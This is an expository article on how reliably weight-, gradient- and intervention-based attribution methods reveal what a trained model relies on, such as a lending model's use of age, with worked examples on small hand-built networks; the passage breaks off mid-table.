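# The reliability of parameter-space attribution for auditing what a trained model relies on

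## What an auditor looks for and the three ways of looking

Parameter-space attribution is a group of methods for finding out what a trained machine-learning model relies on by examining its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model computes its output. An attribution is a score for how much one input, or one part of the model, contributes to the output. Auditors use these scores to check whether a finished model relies on a disallowed feature, meaning an input, or a property of the input, that the model must not use for reasons of law, policy or good sense. This could be the applicant's sex in a lending model, the mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images in a model that reads X-rays, or a hidden trigger phrase that somebody planted in a language model.

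Suppose a bank runs a neural network that estimates each applicant's risk of default. Age is one of the inputs, but the bank's policy is that age must not affect the result. An auditor needs to find out whether the network uses age. "Use" can be defined in several ways, but for now we can say that the network relies on age if changing an applicant's age, and nothing else, changes the output for the sort of applicant the bank actually sees.

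Banks adopt such policies with the law in mind. In the United States, the governing text is *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A creditor may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, but it may not count the age of an applicant who is 62 or older against them. The Bureau amended the regulation in 2026, effective July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Under the amended text, a neutral-looking criterion is not discriminatory merely because one group fares worse under it, but a criterion that a lender deliberately designs or applies as a stand-in for a protected characteristic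 still is. Two organisations sued over the change on October 29, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). While the new text stands, an auditor probably gains less from comparing approval rates between groups than from showing what the model relies on.

### Why accuracy on test data cannot settle it

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on test data, which is the share of examples held back from training that it gets right. Accuracy does not show which inputs the model relied on, and two models can give the same answers while relying on different inputs.

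In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained twelve versions of a default-prediction model on 30,000 records from Taiwan. Half received the applicant's age, education and marital status along with their financial history, and half received the financial history alone. All twelve had an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.78, so an auditor could not have told from accuracy which ones used age. Yet in the versions that had the personal columns, SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gave each of those columns a higher score than any financial variable. Accuracy is also not very informative here because only about a quarter of the records are defaults, so a rule that predicted repayment for everyone would be right about three times in four. Leaving a column out does not remove all its information either, since other columns can act as proxies for it.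 Navya and colleagues could predict an applicant's sex from the remaining columns somewhat better than chance.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made it measurable by asking how much, and how little, a model can rely on a given set of inputs while still predicting well. They studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Using public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they considered a broad class of models that predict the COMPAS score and kept every model whose error was at most about 10 per cent higher than a reference model's. They then calculated how much shuffling race and sex among the defendants would increase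 each model's error. The increase ranged from zero to at most 56 per cent, so a model that ignores race and sex and one that relies on them noticeably can both pass the same accuracy test.

Accuracy does reveal reliance on an input when every accurate model must use it. For a set of three other inputs (age, number of prior offences, and whether the current charge was a felony), the range ran from 77 to 261 per cent, so no model in the class could predict the score well without them. Accuracy rarely reveals reliance on a disallowed feature, because an accurate model can usually do without it, as the models here could do without race and sex. Accurate image classifiers can also differ in what they rely on. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared two classifiers, ResNet and SWAG, that both did well on a task involving glasses, and traced their answers to different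 features, some of them spurious.

Test data can also reward the wrong behaviour. A common collection for training fake-news detectors pairs 21,417 genuine articles from a single newswire with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a classifier on only each article's subject label. It scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 because the real and fake articles never share a label. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A simple word-based model still scored 0.9814 after Verma removed the labels, the newswire's name and the duplicate articles. The remaining cue was house style, spread across so many words that deleting the thousand most heavily weighted ones still left an F1 of 0.926.

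DistilBERT, a larger language model, did even better on held-out articles, with an F1 of 0.9995. Its F1 fell to 0.689 on unfamiliar topics, with the proportions of real and fake articles adjusted to match. On a separate collection of fact-checked claims, every model Verma tried could barely tell true from false. The held-out articles came from the same publishers as the training articles, so a model that only recognized publishers would score as well on them as one that detected falsehood.

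Fresh test data from another source exposed the problem in that case, but such data is not dependable, so an auditor has to examine the model itself. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well several such datasets revealed question-answering models' dependence on documented shortcuts. The datasets differed greatly, and some did worse than an ordinary test set, partly because the new data often contain the same shortcuts as the old.

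### What is inside the model

A neural network is a stack of simple arithmetic. Each input is a number, such as a debt or an age. A hidden unit, so called because it sits between the inputs and the output, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant as well. It then applies a fixed function to the sum. In many networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero:

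ReLU(z) = z if z is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

A hidden unit might have weight 2 on an input x and weight −1 on an input y. If x is 3 and y is 4, the weighted sum is 2 and the unit passes on 2. If x is 1 and y is 4, the sum is −2 and the unit passes on 0. A small network's output is a weighted sum of the values its hidden units pass on. Large networks repeat this pattern through many layers.

The ReLU makes auditing hard because it lets an input affect the output over only part of its range, or raise the output for some applicants and lower it for others. Without the ReLU, a weighted sum of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the auditor could look up the one number that multiplies age.

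A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the output rises or falls as one input changes by a tiny amount. In the unit above, when x is 3 and y is 4, raising x by 0.1 raises the result by 0.2, so the slope for x is 2, and the slope for y is −1. When x is 1, with y still 4, the result is 0 and small changes in x or y don't change it, so both slopes are 0. The input x still matters, since moving it from 1 to 3 changes the result from 0 to 2, but the gradient at that point does not reflect this. Software can also compute the slopes with respect to the weights. Training uses these slopes. A program shows the network examples, finds which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, moves all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats this many times.

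### Three families of method

In their simplest form, weight-based methods need only the trained weights, and they return a score for each input. Gradient-based methods also need data to run through the model, and they return a score for each input on each example, which the auditor can average. Intervention-based methods require running the model while changing an input or switching off a part, and they measure the resulting change in the model's output or error.

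An auditor's options depend on the access the owner allows. A bank may let an outside auditor submit made-up applications but withhold the model's weights, so the auditor can only change the inputs. Fisher and colleagues had less access to COMPAS. They had only the scores it had already given, so they studied imitations of the model. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that some accurate imitation relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

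The families also differ in what their scores measure. Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from causal effect in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a single prediction among its inputs. A causal effect is how the prediction changes when someone intervenes to change a feature. Most attribution methods instead divide credit relative to a chosen starting point, such as an average applicant or an input of all zeros, and a different starting point gives different scores. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the inputs identically. A ranking from a single method therefore depends partly on which method the auditor chose.

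### Two things called parameter-space attribution

Researchers have derived attributions from weights in two different ways. The older method scores each input by multiplying the weights along every route from that input through a hidden unit to the output, then combining the products into one number. These scores rank the columns in the data, which is close to what an auditor of a lending model wants.

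The newer practice splits up the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for several lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. Many different splits do this. For example, the weights (2, 3) split into (2, 0) and (0, 3), but also into (1, 1) and (1, 2). So they add two conditions: the network should need as few components as possible to process any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. They hope that each component then carries out one mechanism. In their example, a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved might be scattered over several layers and still form a single component, and deleting that component should leave the output unchanged on inputs where the network does not use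 the fact.

Braun and colleagues divide a network's weights into components. They also run data through the network and use gradients to estimate which components matter for each input, so their method borrows from the gradient-based family. The components are unlabeled, so if one carries a lending model's dependence on age, the auditor still has to discover which one. But a component need not correspond to any column of the data, which is useful when the disallowed feature is a scanner mark made up of many pixels or a phrase that could appear anywhere in a text.

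### A small network with a known answer

Inspecting real lending models can't show which method to trust, because nobody knows for certain what those models rely on. A network built by hand avoids this problem. The one below has three inputs. The allowed input, a, can stand for an applicant's debt relative to income, measured from the average. The disallowed input, d, can stand for age, in decades above or below the average. The irrelevant input, r, can stand for the last digit of the application number, shifted to centre on zero. The output is a risk score, with higher scores worse for the applicant. The network has six hidden units and no added constants.

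| Hidden unit | What it computes | Its weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(2d) | +1 |
| 2 | ReLU(−2d) | +1 |
| 3 | ReLU(3r) | +1 |
| 4 | ReLU(3r) | −1 |
| 5 | ReLU(a) | +1 |
| 6 | ReLU(−a) | −1 |

The output is the weighted sum of the six:

output = ReLU(2d) + ReLU(−2d) + ReLU(3r) − ReLU(3r) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

It simplifies pair by pair. When d is positive, unit 1 gives 2d and unit 2 gives 0; when d is negative, unit 1 gives 0 and unit 2 gives −2d, which is a positive number. Either way the two add up to twice the size of d without its sign, written 2|d|. Units 3 and 4 compute the same thing and enter the output with opposite signs, so they cancel for every value of r. Units 5 and 6 rebuild a: if a is positive, unit 5 supplies it, and if a is negative, unit 6 gives −a, which the weight of −1 turns back into a. Hence

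output = a + 2|d|

For an applicant with a = 1, d = −2 and r = 1, the six units give 0, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The output is 0 + 4 + 3 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 5, which matches 1 + 2 × 2.

In the lending example, the network adds risk points the further an applicant's age is from the average, in either direction. Someone twenty years older than average and someone twenty years younger both get 4 extra points. This breaks the bank's policy, and it also breaks the American rule when it counts an elderly applicant's age against them. Age works as d here because it varies by degree. If d were sex, coded as +1 and −1, |d| would equal 1 for everyone, and every applicant would get the same 2 points.

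An auditor should conclude that this network uses a and d and ignores r, even though its largest weights, the two 3s, belong to r.

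## Deciding what counts as reliance

The small network computes a + 2|d|, so under the working definition it relies on age, because changing d alone changes the output. But suppose age has nothing to do with default among the bank's real applicants. An attribution method that gave d a high score would then help someone auditing the network but mislead someone studying the causes of default. We therefore can't judge whether the method is right until we settle what "relies on" means.

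### Two kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the known right answer against which researchers score a method. It can describe either the process that generated the data, where a feature counts if it drives the outcome, or the trained function, where a feature counts if changing it changes the output. All models trained on the same data share the first kind of ground truth, but two equally accurate models can differ in the second, as the models of the COMPAS score did.

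An auditor usually wants to know what function the model computes, because the bank is responsible for what its model does. Many benchmarks instead test against the process that generated the data. Researchers who simulate their data know that process exactly. They still have to examine the trained model to learn what function it computes.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, divide the question further by asking what would make a feature irrelevant. They give five answers:

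- The model's output never changes when the feature changes, whatever the other features are.
- The feature on its own carries no information about the outcome.
- The feature adds no information once all the other features are known.
- The best model of a given type predicts just as well without the feature.
- Intervening on the feature in the world leaves the outcome as it was.

The working definition of reliance is the opposite of the first answer, limited to inputs that matter. Without that limit, a network that responded to age only when it was above 150 would count as relying on age.

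These answers can conflict even in small examples. Raskutti and colleagues describe two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither input alone gives any information about the outcome, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but together they determine it, so an accurate model has to use both. They advise against comparing methods in benchmarks unless the methods are known to target the same kind of irrelevance.

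Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which method is better depends on the choice of ground truth. They compared two versions of Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The versions differ in how they fill in the features that are still unknown. The interventional version draws their values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The observational version draws values that fit the known ones, so an applicant known to be 25 gets a short credit history typical of that age.

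In one test, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random, added up their activity with some noise, and treated the result as each patient's response to a drug. They then trained a linear model that keeps few features and tends to pick only some genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. In the other test, a model predicted default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-scored, and the predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

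On this evidence, neither version is better in general, because the gene test was about finding the process behind the data and the loan test was about finding what changes the model's output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had argued that the interventional version is the right way to drop a feature. For an audit they are right, since the observational version can give credit to a column that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues found this in a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received observational credit because it correlates with the inputs, even though it was not one of them.

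### A feature that only cancels noise

The two kinds of ground truth come apart most clearly over suppressor variables. Let z be the quantity to predict, either +1 or −1 with equal chance. Let e be noise that is unrelated to z, with average 0 and variance 1. The model receives two inputs:

x1 = z + e

x2 = e

Suppose a model predicts z from two inputs, x1 = z + e and x2 = e, where e is noise independent of z. The model x1 − x2 is perfect because the noise cancels. It uses x2, even though x2 alone is no help in predicting z. If z is 1 and e is 0.5, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5 and the output is 1. Raising x2 to 1.5 without changing x1 lowers the output to 0.

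Three common scores give these results:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, which here equals the gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in average squared error after shuffling the input | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance of the input with the output | 1 | 0 |

Shuffling x2 gives each example some other example's noise, e′. The output becomes z + e − e′, and its average squared error is the variance of e − e′, which is 2. A method called Pattern scores each input by its covariance with the output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Without shuffling, the output equals z, which is unrelated to x2, so x2 scores zero.

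*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the general case ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, where c is 1 in the example above. The best model then has weights α and −αc·s1/s2, where α is a scaling constant, and shuffling x2 raises the error by 2α²c²s1². The weight on x2 and its shuffling score are therefore both nonzero unless c is zero. Pattern gives x2 a score of zero at every value of c.

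That makes Pattern the best of the three for learning which inputs carry information about z, but the worst for learning what the model uses. It also fails on the small network if applicants' ages are spread evenly on both sides of the average and are unrelated to a, because the covariance between d and a + 2|d| is then zero. A test for any form of dependence, including nonlinear ones, would detect d in that case, but it could not detect x2 in the suppressor model, because that model's output is independent of x2.

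Suppressors occur in ordinary data. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 130 after 110 grams is about what a healthy person would show. After 10 grams, a healthy person should be near 89 and a diabetic near 129, so a reading of 130 suggests diabetes. Breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease, but a good model has to use it to interpret the glucose reading.

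Observational Shapley values give carbohydrate a negative score here, which a careless reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe therefore propose a variant that uses a known causal diagram and gives carbohydrate no importance. This corrects the claim about diabetes, but it would give the wrong answer to an auditor who needs to know whether the model uses the breakfast record.

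Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to protected attributes in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A hiring model may put weight on such an attribute only to remove its influence from another column. They conclude that a high score for the attribute does not necessarily mean the model "uses" it, and that in a case like x1 − x2, intervening on x2 would not change the output.

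Whether that last claim is right depends on what the intervention changes. Suppose a blood marker's normal level differs between the sexes, and a model subtracts the difference. If an auditor edits the sex column but not the marker reading, the output changes. But if the patient had been of the other sex all along, the marker would have differed too, and the two changes would cancel out. Haufe and colleagues are right about this second kind of change, which is also the kind that counterfactual fairness considers. A prediction meets that standard if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that follows from membership changed as well.

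An auditor has to specify which change in the inputs the rule concerns. Reliance, as defined here, concerns a change to one input while the others are held fixed. A lending model that used sex to correct another input would probably break the American credit regulation even if men and women received similar scores, though the same correction could be good practice in medicine.

### The benchmark of Wilming and colleagues

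*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed test of attribution methods on suppressors. It used generated images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor that varied at random regardless of class appeared in the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper right corner therefore carried no information about the class, but a model could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

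For each of five signal strengths, the researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and kept 200 for validation. They then scored the pixels with more than a dozen methods, including the weights themselves, Pattern, two forms of permutation importance, SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single example. They judged each method by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen other pixel. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

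At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right. Pattern and three related methods came close to an AUROC of 1, SHAP did moderately well, and LIME and both forms of permutation importance levelled off at a median of about 0.6. Permutation importance gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which held only signal, than to the upper right, which held only the distractor.

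Wilming and colleagues consider this a failure of the popular methods. People tend to assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. A doctor who sees sex highlighted, for example, may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. This warning matters for anyone using a model to learn about a disease.

An auditor would read these results differently, because the classifiers did use the upper right corner and a method that highlighted it showed a real dependence. If that corner had held a hospital's scanner mark, Pattern would have earned its near-perfect score partly by leaving out what the auditor was looking for. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the target, and they accept that the former may be useful for debugging.

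The low-scoring methods aren't necessarily good at auditing. A method with an AUROC of 0.6 against the signal pixels could represent the classifier faithfully or poorly. Determining which would have required comparing each method's scores with each pixel's effect on the output, which a linear model's weights give directly.

Wilming and colleagues object that suppressors and informative features are correlated, so changing one alone creates inputs that never occur. In the example above, x1 − x2 is always +1 or −1 in real data, but the edit made it 0. An auditor should therefore check that the edited inputs are plausible. The objection is often weaker in lending, since two applicants of different ages can easily have the same debt and income.

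### Reliance through a proxy

A model's output can also correlate with a disallowed feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model receives a permitted input p and a disallowed input d, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The model outputs p. Changing d while holding p fixed doesn't change the output, so the weight, gradient and permutation importance of d are all zero. But the output has a correlation of 0.9 with d, and applicants one unit higher on d score 0.9 higher on average.

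The zeros are correct because the model does not rely on d. Observational Shapley values would give d some credit. If p averages 0.9d among people with a given d, an applicant with d = 1 and p = 0.9 has an output of 0.9. The observational version assigns 0.45 to each input, while the interventional version assigns all 0.9 to p. An auditor can infer from the even split that the model uses something related to d, but correlating the output with d shows this more plainly.

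The auditor also cannot always find proxies by checking columns one at a time. Suppose one column is d + u and another is d − u, where u is unrelated to d and has the same variance. Each column has a correlation of only about 0.71 with d, but a model that adds them outputs exactly 2d.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, handle such combinations by examining components of a linear model. A component keeps some fraction, from none to all, of each term in the model's sum. They call a component a proxy if its association and its influence each reach a chosen threshold. Association is the component's squared correlation with the protected attribute, and influence is the component's variance divided by the output's variance. For the model that outputs p, the association is 0.9² = 0.81 and the influence is 1. For the sum of the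 two columns, both are 1.

An auditor should set these thresholds before seeing the results, because the model that outputs p fails with an association threshold of 0.80 but passes with one of 0.85. The auditor also has to decide which inputs are exempt. Yeom and colleagues let the user name an input whose use the business can justify, and then search for proxies that don't depend on it. Debt relative to income, for example, may correlate with age, but few people would want a bank to ignore it.

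Another choice is whether to judge the model's final output or the steps inside it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank that uses postcodes to pick out white applicants for loans. To hide the pattern, the bank also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Approvals then show no association with race, but a step inside the program still sorts applicants by race and acts on the result. Finding that step requires access to the program. In another example, the bank uses a selection of postcodes that is unrelated to race. Race could still be inferred from an applicant's postcode, but the bank does not use that inference, so the paper does not count it as proxy use.

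Datta and colleagues leave human judgement to decide which proxies are acceptable, and the law only partly settles this. In the United States, lenders still may not deliberately use proxies, but federal regulators have largely stopped acting against those that only produce unequal results. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other agencies in dropping such claims. That policy could change again if the lawsuit that Rouzer described succeeds. A bank that wants its audit to stay useful might ask both whether the model relies on the disallowed column and how strongly its output tracks that column through other columns.

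### Ways of getting a known answer

To score a method, researchers need a model whose reliance they know. The simplest approach is to simulate data with coefficients they choose. A researcher draws three inputs u, v and w at random, computes an outcome such as 3u + v plus noise, and trains a network to predict the outcome from all three inputs. A good method should rank u first, v second and w last.

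A network trained on the data may not learn the intended rule. If u and v are nearly identical, the functions 4u, 4v and 2u + 2v all predict about as well as that rule, and the network may learn any of them. If it learns 4u, a method that gives v a score of zero has described the network correctly, but the benchmark counts that score as an error. Chen and colleagues' gene test had this flaw as a test of faithfulness to the model, because their model had kept only some of the correlated genes.

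A network can also learn patterns that are not in the rule. At the lowest signal strength in Wilming and colleagues' benchmark, the images held no information about the class. The classifiers were right half the time on new images, as expected, but about 60 per cent of the time on their training images, because they had fitted chance patterns in the training data. They therefore relied on pixels even though the process that generated the images did not connect any pixel with the class.

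Ecologists often simulate a species by taking real maps of variables such as temperature and rainfall, inventing a rule for where the species can live, and generating sightings from that rule. The test is more realistic because the inputs have the correlations found in nature. But those correlations also give the network more ways to predict the sightings without learning the invented rule, so it is even less certain that the network learned it. Good predictions on held-out sites cannot show that it did, for the same reason that accuracy cannot show what a model relies on in an audit.

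In a hand-built network, the function a + 2|d| can be worked out directly from the weights, so a method that misses d is definitely wrong. But the builder chose those weights, perhaps to make a particular method fail, and training might rarely produce anything like them. A failure on such a network proves that the method can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often the method fails on trained models.

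A planted dependence comes closest to the auditor's problem. A researcher might add a small mark to most training images of one class, train the model, and then check that adding or removing the mark changes the output. Haufe and colleagues list related benchmarks, including brain scans with artificial lesions and synthetic images in which the colour of one part of an object determines the class. Without the check on the output, the model may have ignored the mark, which is also the weakness of simulated data. Even with the check, the researcher knows only one thing the model relies on. If a method also flags the image's background, that could be a false alarm or a real dependence that nobody planted. A planted dependence may also be cleaner and easier to find than those that models learn on their own.

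With simulated data, too, researchers can check what the model learned by varying each input of the trained network and comparing its response with the intended rule. An attribution method's score then reflects only its own errors, not those of training. The check somewhat favors intervention-based methods, because it is itself an intervention and measures nearly the same thing they do. It still suits an audit, because the auditor also defines reliance by what happens when an input changes.

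## Scoring inputs from the weights

An auditor can calculate two commonly used scores from the weights alone. Garson published one in 1991, and Goh modified it in 1995. Olden and colleagues developed the other, the connection weight score, in the early 2000s for ecology.

Both scores start from the paths that connect an input to the output. In a network with one hidden layer, each path passes through one hidden unit. Let w_ij be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j the weight from that unit to the output. The path's product is w_ij × v_j. In the small network that computes a + 2|d|, the path from d through unit 1 has the product 2 × 1 = 2, and the one through unit 2 has the product −2 × 1 = −2.

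### The connection weight score

The connection weight score of an input is the sum of its path products, with their signs:

score of i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

For the small network this gives:

- a: (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2
- d: (2 × 1) + (−2 × 1) = 0
- r: (3 × 1) + (3 × −1) = 0

An auditor who relied on these numbers would clear the bank of using age, even though the output contains 2|d|.

The two zero scores have different causes. Units 3 and 4 do cancel, but the score for d is zero because it adds the paths through units 1 and 2, which are never on together for any applicant. The score also overstates the effect of a, whose true slope is 1, because it counts units 5 and 6 as if both were always on.

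*Variable importance using connection weights*, a documentation page for the R package NeuralNetTools, lists this cancellation as an advantage over Garson's score, which uses only absolute sizes and can therefore mislead when paths oppose each other. That is correct for r but wrong for d, and an auditor cannot tell from the sum alone which case applies. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) recommended the connection weight score after a simulation study, but Fischer (2015) found Garson's preferable.

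### Garson's score and its competing formulas

Garson's score divides each hidden unit among the inputs. In the form that many papers print, input i's share of unit j is

|w_ij v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj v_j|

where the sum runs over all the inputs k. The auditor adds up each input's shares across the hidden units and rescales the totals so that they come to 100 per cent.

The output weight v_j appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|. A hidden unit that hardly affects the output then counts as much as one that dominates it. Another formula, also under Garson's name, avoids this by multiplying each share by the size of the output weight before adding:

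total for i = Σ_j |v_j| × |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|

These will be called the cancelling version and the output-weighted version here.

The choice between the cancelling and output-weighted versions can reverse a ranking. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with six hidden units, trained to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes a dye. Its inputs were the ratio of the two enzymes and the concentrations of the substrate and the product. The cancelling version scored the substrate above the enzyme ratio, at 52.33 per cent against 20.94 per cent, while the output-weighted version scored the ratio higher, at 54.99 per cent against 37.83 per cent.

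The weights in Ding and colleagues' table explain the reversal. One hidden unit has about 90 per cent of the total absolute output weight, and the enzyme ratio accounts for about 60 per cent of the input weight into that unit. The substrate dominates the input to three of the other units, which barely affect the output. Ding and colleagues regard the loss of the output weights as a defect, and they report the 54.99 per cent in their abstract. They also print Olden's formula with absolute values, which cannot produce the negative score they report for the product. The scores in their table match the signed formula.

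Software doesn't settle which formula is Garson's. The code in NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* multiplies by the absolute output weights and then divides by each hidden unit's total, so the output weights cancel. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, give a formula in which they also cancel. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, give the output-weighted version. Their network predicted phenolic compounds and glucose from the same hidden units, so the cancelling version would have given each input the same share for both, regardless of what the network had learned about either.

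At least two other formulas are also called Garson's method. *Prediction of speed of sound of deep eutectic solvents*, a chemistry paper from August 2025, uses the output weights without taking their absolute values, so an input's shares in different units can cancel. *NeuralSens* (2020), which introduces another package for analysing networks, describes the method as a sum of absolute path products, with no division within units.

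On the small network, the formulas give these results:

| Formula | a | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson, cancelling version | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Garson, output-weighted version | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Garson, with signed output weights | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sum of absolute path products | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Connection weight score | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest change in output per unit of input | 1 | 2 | 0 |

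The three inputs get equal shares because each hidden unit here has only one input, which gets all the credit for that unit, and each input feeds two units. Mendez and colleagues suggest treating inputs with above-average Garson scores as important. That rule can't distinguish the inputs here, since all three have exactly the average score, including the one the network ignores.

The version with signed output weights finds d but gives a score of zero to a, because units 5 and 6 have opposite output weights. The sum of absolute path products ranks the ignored input first. No formula in the table ranks the inputs correctly. If a report names "Garson's algorithm" as its method without giving the formula, readers can't tell which of these numbers the method would produce.

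### Changing the weights without changing the model

The output-weighted version has a further problem. For any positive number k, ReLU(kz) equals k × ReLU(z). Anyone can therefore multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by k, divide its output weight by k, and leave the function exactly as it was. (A constant added inside the unit has to be multiplied by k too.)

Suppose the bank doubles the input weight of unit 1 from 2 to 4 and halves its output weight from 1 to 0.5. An applicant with d = 3 used to get 6 × 1 = 6 points from this unit and still gets 12 × 0.5 = 6. But the output-weighted total for d falls from 2 to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while the totals for a and r stay at 2. The share of d therefore falls from 33.3 per cent to 1.5 / 5.5, or 27.3 per cent.

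Applying a factor of 100 to both of d's units would reduce its total to 0.02 and its share to about 0.5 per cent. A bank that wanted to hide its use of age could do this after training, and no test of the model's outputs would reveal the edit.

The connection weight score and the sum of absolute path products don't change, because each path product contains both k and 1/k. The cancelling version doesn't change either, since k multiplies all of the unit's input weights equally, but it gets this stability by leaving out how much the unit matters. Hidden units with a logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, don't allow this exact exchange. Many of the applied papers use such units, so the bank's trick would change the output of their networks.

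A user named rboire proposed on the forum of the software company SAS that each variable's contribution could be measured by adding up its absolute input weights. Wendy Czika of SAS replied that the company did not generally advise this, since completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

### When the connection weight score is exact

If the hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, the network's output is, apart from a constant,

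Σ_j v_j (Σ_i w_ij x_i) = Σ_i (Σ_j w_ij v_j) x_i

The bracket on the right is the connection weight score. In such a linear network, it equals the regression coefficient of input i, which is how much the output rises when x_i rises by 1 and the other inputs stay fixed. Mendez and colleagues give this derivation and then apply the score to networks with logistic units. On their data from studies of metabolism, it picked out metabolites similar to those found by a standard linear method. This agreement is reassuring to the extent that the networks had learned a nearly linear rule.

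A test on linear data can't expose the weaknesses of Garson's score. *Variable importance in neural networks*, a post on the blog R is my friend, tested a signed variant of the score on 10,000 simulated observations. Each had eight inputs and an outcome that was a linear function of them plus noise. The scores closely followed the true coefficients, and the post concluded "with certainty" that they were reliable. It left squared terms and interactions for later.

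Curvature is what defeats the connection weight score on a + 2|d|, where the slope for d is 2 on one side of the average and −2 on the other. Interactions can hide every input at once. Consider a network with four hidden units:

output = ReLU(a + d) + ReLU(−a − d) − ReLU(a − d) − ReLU(−a + d)

If a and d are both 1, the output is 2. If a is −1 and d is 1, the output is −2. Age raises the risk score of applicants with high debt and lowers it for applicants with low debt. But the path products for a are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and those for d are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so both inputs have a connection weight score of zero, as if the network relied on neither input.

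The score also leaves out the constants that most networks add inside their hidden units, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out. The example weights in the NeuralNetTools documentation show how much this can matter. They describe a network with two inputs, X1 and X2, and two hidden units:

| Constant | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
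| 13.12 | 1.49 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

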